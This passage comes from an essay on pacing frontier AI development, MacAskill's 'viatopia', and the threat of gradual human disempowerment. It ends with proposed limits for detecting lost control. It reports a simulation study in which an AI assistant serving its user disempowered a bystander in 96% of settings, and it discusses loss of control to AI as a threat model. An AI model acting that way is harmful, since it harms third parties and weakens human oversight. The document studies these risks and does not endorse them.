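Irving argues that promising to pause once rivals do is no easier for a company than simply pausing. A company that simply pauses can define the pause to suit its own teams. To keep a promise that depends on its rivals, it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about them, which companies rarely do. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay its work have the same difficulty, since they depend on what it knows about its competitors.

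### Who could make everyone stop

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves the decision to stop with the company.

The first of his reasons depends on how much the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, the speed of progress depends increasingly on computing power, so the US could give up some time now and still stay ahead. This would no longer hold if controls on chip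 exports failed. The argument supports a slowdown, but not an indefinite halt by one country.

Companies may not be legally free to arrange a joint halt themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg refused to join the push for pacing, citing liability and competition, and that plaintiffs now make the same argument in an antitrust suit against four rivals. If a court agreed with them, the joint halt that Plan C relies on could be illegal without a government's permission.

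Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, doesn't want the companies to decide when to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but notes that Amodei still prepared to take Anthropic public. He thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they get in its way.

Karpf uses the embedded evaluators as an example. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators paid a fifth as much as the company's employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if the company pays them equally well, they depend on its money. Karpf compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed as a check on the energy company Enron. The November proposal to make evaluators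 compulsory addresses part of this criticism, though a law would still have to specify who pays them.

A government can force a company to stop, as the US Commerce Department did in June when it made Anthropic switch off two models. But the United States can't do the same to a developer in China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down too.

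## Viatopia: aiming for a waystation instead of a destination

A slowdown gives people more time, but they still have to decide where to go. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, William MacAskill (2026) proposes that people aim for a *viatopia*, a stopping point from which society is well placed to reach "a near-best future, whatever that might look like". MacAskill is a philosopher at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. People can aim for a viatopia without agreeing on a final goal, just as adventurers lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around without knowing where they should end up.

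### What a viatopia would contain

MacAskill starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. He suggests that a society might have similar goods, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

He adds conditions that would help a society steer. Such a society would keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and organise its debates so that better arguments win over time. It would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

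The idea of viatopia grew out of the *long reflection*, a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people work out what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had promoted the long reflection earlier, and MacAskill now treats it as one of several possible viatopias. Another is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals but can't impose them on each other, and people can leave any community. A viatopia needn't last long, because superintelligent advisers might do the thinking quickly.

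MacAskill also defines viatopia precisely, as any society with an expected score of at least 50 on a scale where extinction scores 0 and a guaranteed best feasible outcome scores 100. A society with even odds of extinction and the best outcome would therefore qualify. For people who reject such scores, he offers a stricter version that requires a very low probability of an astronomically bad outcome. That version is closer to an engineer's constraint, because it limits the risk of disaster directly instead of letting a good average offset it.

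### Blueprints and small repairs

Utopian planners decide what an ideal society looks like and work back from it. An agreed picture can show which problems matter most, and some changes work only if everyone makes them together. Sweden, for example, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in 1967, and couldn't have done it gradually. MacAskill objects that past utopias now look dystopian, although their designers were confident. Our descendants would probably find ours just as bad.

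Karl Popper made the classic case for the opposite approach, which he called *piecemeal engineering*, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Reformers fight the worst evils they can see instead of pursuing the greatest ultimate good. People who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that hunger is bad, and hungry people can tell them whether a reform helped. Changing one institution at a time also limits the damage from a mistake and makes its cause easier to find than if everything changed at once. And carrying out a blueprint for a whole society takes a powerful central government, which tends to silence the complaints it would need to learn from.

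In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how officials work in practice. Nobody can rank every value or foresee every consequence, so officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. They learn something about the next step from the last one, and they can soon correct an error. They can also agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. In Lindblom's example, American liberals supported wider old-age insurance to strengthen welfare, and conservatives supported it to weaken union demands for private pensions. Lindblom's method is close to predictive control without a terminal condition.

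MacAskill sees considerable merit in this approach but thinks it is insufficient for the transition to superintelligence. Many huge problems will arrive at once, and people will need a way to rank them, for example to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down and invest in wisdom and security. Solving the most urgent problem first might secure short-term gains at the expense of the long term. Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill in February 2026, summarises a further worry that fixing obvious problems one at a time could miss threats to humanity's existence.

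In 1964 Yehezkel Dror, an early critic of Lindblom, argued that muddling through works only when present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them change much. AI development changes both the problems and the means. Popper's method also depends on mistakes staying small and visible, but some AI mistakes might be large and hard to see.

A reader of MacAskill's essay asked when aiming for viatopia would lead to different actions than piecemeal reform, since a piecemeal reformer would also want abundance and low risk. The two differ when a step makes things worse now but leaves people better placed later. MacAskill compares piecemeal reform to a climber who only walks uphill and so may never leave a low hill to reach a high one. The savings planner made a similar mistake by putting no value on leftover capital and consuming everything.

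The interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, suggested to MacAskill that viatopia might be trivially obvious. MacAskill conceded that it was "not the most substantive thing" and called it a framework for organising people's thinking. The concept has to be more specific to guide decisions as a terminal set guides a controller. People would have to be able to recognise a viatopia, reach it within their planning horizon, and keep society there.

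### Recognising a viatopia

David Mathers, another reader, asked why people should be better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. If they aren't, aiming for a viatopia instead gains nothing. MacAskill's analogy partly answers this, because you can recognise high ground without knowing your destination. But the formal definition depends on how close a society is likely to come to the best feasible outcome, and people can't estimate that without some idea of what a good outcome is.

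The items on the list are easier to check, but not equally so.

| Feature | What people could measure | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Very low catastrophic risk | Forecasts, security tests | Dangers nobody has thought of |
| Open options | Whether they can reverse recent large decisions | Options that closed unnoticed |
| Reflection on values | How often people reconsider their views | Whether the new views are better |
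| Fair deliberation | Who takes part, and whether evidence changes votes | Whether the better argument won |
| Stability | How hard it is to overturn the rules | Whether the rules deserve to last |

Wei Dai, who often writes about such questions, challenged the third and fourth rows. He argues that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or philosophical training to reflect well on their values. Dai thinks a viatopia would need a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophical questions, one that everyone would find convincing. That standard may be too high, since courts and scientific journals work tolerably well without such a breakthrough. But his objection does show that people could disagree about whether they had reached viatopia.

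### Getting there a month at a time

MacAskill is more confident that people can help prevent catastrophe than that they can do much to improve the long-term future. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, his earlier series *Better Futures* calls this doubt the strongest argument against its own perspective. To make progress, he suggests starting small.

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes a scenario in which the leading country pauses frontier AI development for one month. Its leaders might then see that they need more time and extend the pause, possibly more than once. A world constitutional convention could similarly start by writing a constitution that lasts only a year. Nobody has to decide at the start how long to reflect, and each later decision benefits from better information.

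The same process can entrench a dictatorship. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", where *lock-in* means that an arrangement becomes very hard to undo. As with the risk of failure in each AI generation, a government with a constant chance of losing power in each period would eventually fall. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has an 81% chance of ruling forever. The point of no return can therefore come long before anyone has the means to rule indefinitely.

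The same arithmetic applies to a pause that gets easier to renew. One reader pointed out, however, that people who are reflecting may change their minds about whether to continue, whereas a dictator wants to stay in power throughout. Another reader warned that if advocates describe a short pause as the start of a long one, opponents will resist even the short one.

Competition from rivals also limits this plan. A country that is three months ahead can take a one-month pause and perhaps a second, but it can't keep its lead through a fourth unless others pause as well.

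Another critic, Tristan Katz, thought any positive vision of superintelligence should come with a warning that delaying it is the priority. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he favours slowing down once AI is automating AI research. Like other critics of an immediate halt to training runs, he worried about careless rivals and stockpiled computing power.

### Guarding options without locking them in

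Even if people reached a viatopia, the formal definition doesn't guarantee that they could stay in it. The society with even odds of the best outcome and extinction scores 50 today, but its score will become 100 or 0 once events decide between the two. In an invariant set, there is always an action that is certain to keep the system inside, and a favourable average score doesn't guarantee that such an action exists.

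The list has a different problem, because openness and stability conflict. If a society needs a two-thirds majority to change its rules, a 60% majority can't abolish free debate, but it also can't correct an injustice in the rules. If the society needs only a simple majority, the same 60% can do both, because any threshold applies equally to good and bad changes.

MacAskill's model is the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. In Wiblin's summary, the convention locked in a process rather than a particular outcome, and that process allowed experiments. But the convention also locked in some outcomes. The Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people, and it still guarantees every state an equal vote in the Senate unless that state consents to lose it. The founders may have needed these bargains to agree on any process.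 A commenter on *Bootstrapping to viatopia* similarly argued that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions is itself a gradual slide into lock-in.

Keeping risk low can also conflict with keeping options open. Mathers noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power. In the interview, MacAskill argued strongly for spreading power widely, because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views and meets too little disagreement to improve them. He acknowledged that if many actors could each cause a catastrophe, it would be safer to have fewer of them.

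### Losing control one sensible step at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that would be especially hard to catch by judging each step separately. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on people to function. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture can't survive if it kills its members. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence disappears, and people have to rely on votes, laws and property alone.

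A firm replaces its staff and then its managers with AI because it is cheaper, and its rivals have to follow. Suppose each of 100 firms can gain 5 points by handing its decisions to AI, but with each handover the owners of every firm lose 0.1 points of influence over the economy. A firm that hands over its decisions is 4.9 points better off than if it had refused. But if all 100 do so, each gains 5 points and loses 10, which leaves it 5 points worse off than if none had.

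In culture, AI would produce more and more of the news, stories and companionship that shape what people want. Until now, cultures have had to keep people alive and productive. Once nobody needs human labour, ideas that harm people could spread without weakening the societies that hold them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, one of MacAskill's colleagues, disagrees with much of the paper but praises its discussion of culture.

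*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares future governments with those that live on oil revenue. Taxes on AI could replace taxes on wages, and a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. Norway's example suggests that such neglect isn't inevitable, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the three processes to reinforce one another. Firms run by AI could pay for favourable laws, and a culture made by AI could make further handovers look wise. They expect the loss of influence to be permanent and think it could lead to human extinction. In their view, making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss of influence.

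*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates that last claim with simple simulations, showing that an assistant can serve its user and still weaken someone else. In each setting, an AI helped one person while a bystander was present. When the AI could intervene directly and pursued what it inferred to be the user's goal, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of the settings. When it tried to increase the user's power to achieve goals in general, the figure was 27%.

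People might not notice in time that they are handing over too many decisions. Suppose that each year they hand over a tenth of the important decisions they still make, and that they can reverse the process only while they make at least 30% of all such decisions. They make 31% after 11 years and 28% after 12. The twelfth handover is smaller than any before it, but it takes them past the point of no return. Abundance, scientific knowledge and trade could all have improved in every one of those years, so people watching most of MacAskill's societal goods would see no warning.

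### Whether people would let it happen

Davidson mainly objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Wealthy people would also decide what culture they pay for. He accepts that power could become extremely concentrated, but that isn't the same as everyone losing it. Ord noted in a discussion of markets under MacAskill's essay that an economy can be efficient in the technical sense even if one person thrives and 8 billion are miserable.

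Defenders of the paper reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Wages give people something to live on if they lose their savings, and people without wages lack that protection. Ownership can also become a formality, as it has for the British king, who has no say over the taxes officials collect in his name. Culture also shapes what people want to buy, so their spending may not keep culture in check. But the comparison with kings also counts against the defenders, because Charles I and Louis XVI lost their power in open and bloody conflicts, not through an unnoticed drift.

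Davidson also doubts that the few people who run leading countries and AI companies would let themselves be disempowered if truthful AI advisers warned them. He considers this about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. One reply is that leaders may see what is coming and still choose to take power now and lose it later, because if they refused, they would lose to someone who accepted. The crux is whether a small group with good advice can coordinate, and the disputes over pacing AI development suggest this is hard even when the danger is widely discussed.

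Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI could be good. Well-aligned AI might be wiser and less selfish than people, and refusing its help might be a grave mistake. But if people misjudged how well aligned it was, they would want to be able to take the decisions back.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies argue, organise and resist, and even the expectation of advanced AI may provoke a sudden political upheaval, which makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible. But resistance can correct the decline only if it begins while people still have something to bargain with, such as labour that others need.

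Davidson similarly argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. But they have to notice it first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect subtle losses of control until they have given up their authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments respond to one visible crisis after another while the slow loss of control continues.

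### A limit that would have caught the drift

To stop the process, people would need a measurable limit that is crossed before recovery becomes impossible. Several candidate limits would miss at least one version of the drift.

| Possible limit | How the drift could get past it |
|---|---|
| People's share of all income stays high | A few owners receive most of it, or owners no longer direct what they own |
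| A person signs every important decision | The person approves whatever the AI recommends |
| Everyone can achieve a wide variety of goals | AI provides for everyone, but nobody can change the rules |
| Voters can remove their rulers peacefully | Old and new rulers depend on the same AI |
| People can take any function back from AI in time | They keep the skill but lose the authority to use it |

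The third limit comes from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. It combines this power across people and over time, accounting for how fairly it is distributed, because a simple total would be the same whether ten people had one unit each or one person had all ten. But the measure leaves out a person's influence over other people's power, which is a large part of politics.

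The fourth is Popper's test of democracy, which is whether people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. People can apply it without agreeing on who should rule or what rulers should aim for. Popper's piecemeal reformer therefore already had something like an invariant, though Popper devised the test for human rulers.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first large study of its kind, shows that some measurement is already possible. It found AI assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain. But the study looked at individuals, and a country could lose control of its institutions even if every citizen used AI sensibly.

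The fifth limit comes closest to what an invariant set requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic means of restoring their influence, so a direct test is whether those means still work.

Suppose a tax office hands its work to AI. At first 100 of its staff can still do the job themselves, but that number falls by 10% a year, and the office needs 50 to run without AI. It has 53 after six years and 48 after seven. Its accuracy may have risen every year, so its ordinary performance figures would look excellent. A yearly drill without AI would reveal the problem only in year seven. If the office had to start retraining people as soon as fewer than 60 could do the job, it would start after year five, two years before the number fell below 50.

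Such a rule wouldn't require people to agree on an ideal society, and it would let them delegate as much as they liked as long as they could reverse it. One office passing its drill doesn't show that a thousand could manage without AI at the same time, especially if they all relied on the same retired experts. The drill also tests skills, not whether those who control the AI would give it up.

Keeping people in practice also costs money. A firm that keeps 50 people in practice would lose business to a rival that doesn't, so the rule would have to apply to both. Governments would be most likely to impose it while they still depended on their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends that they tax AI early for the same reason.
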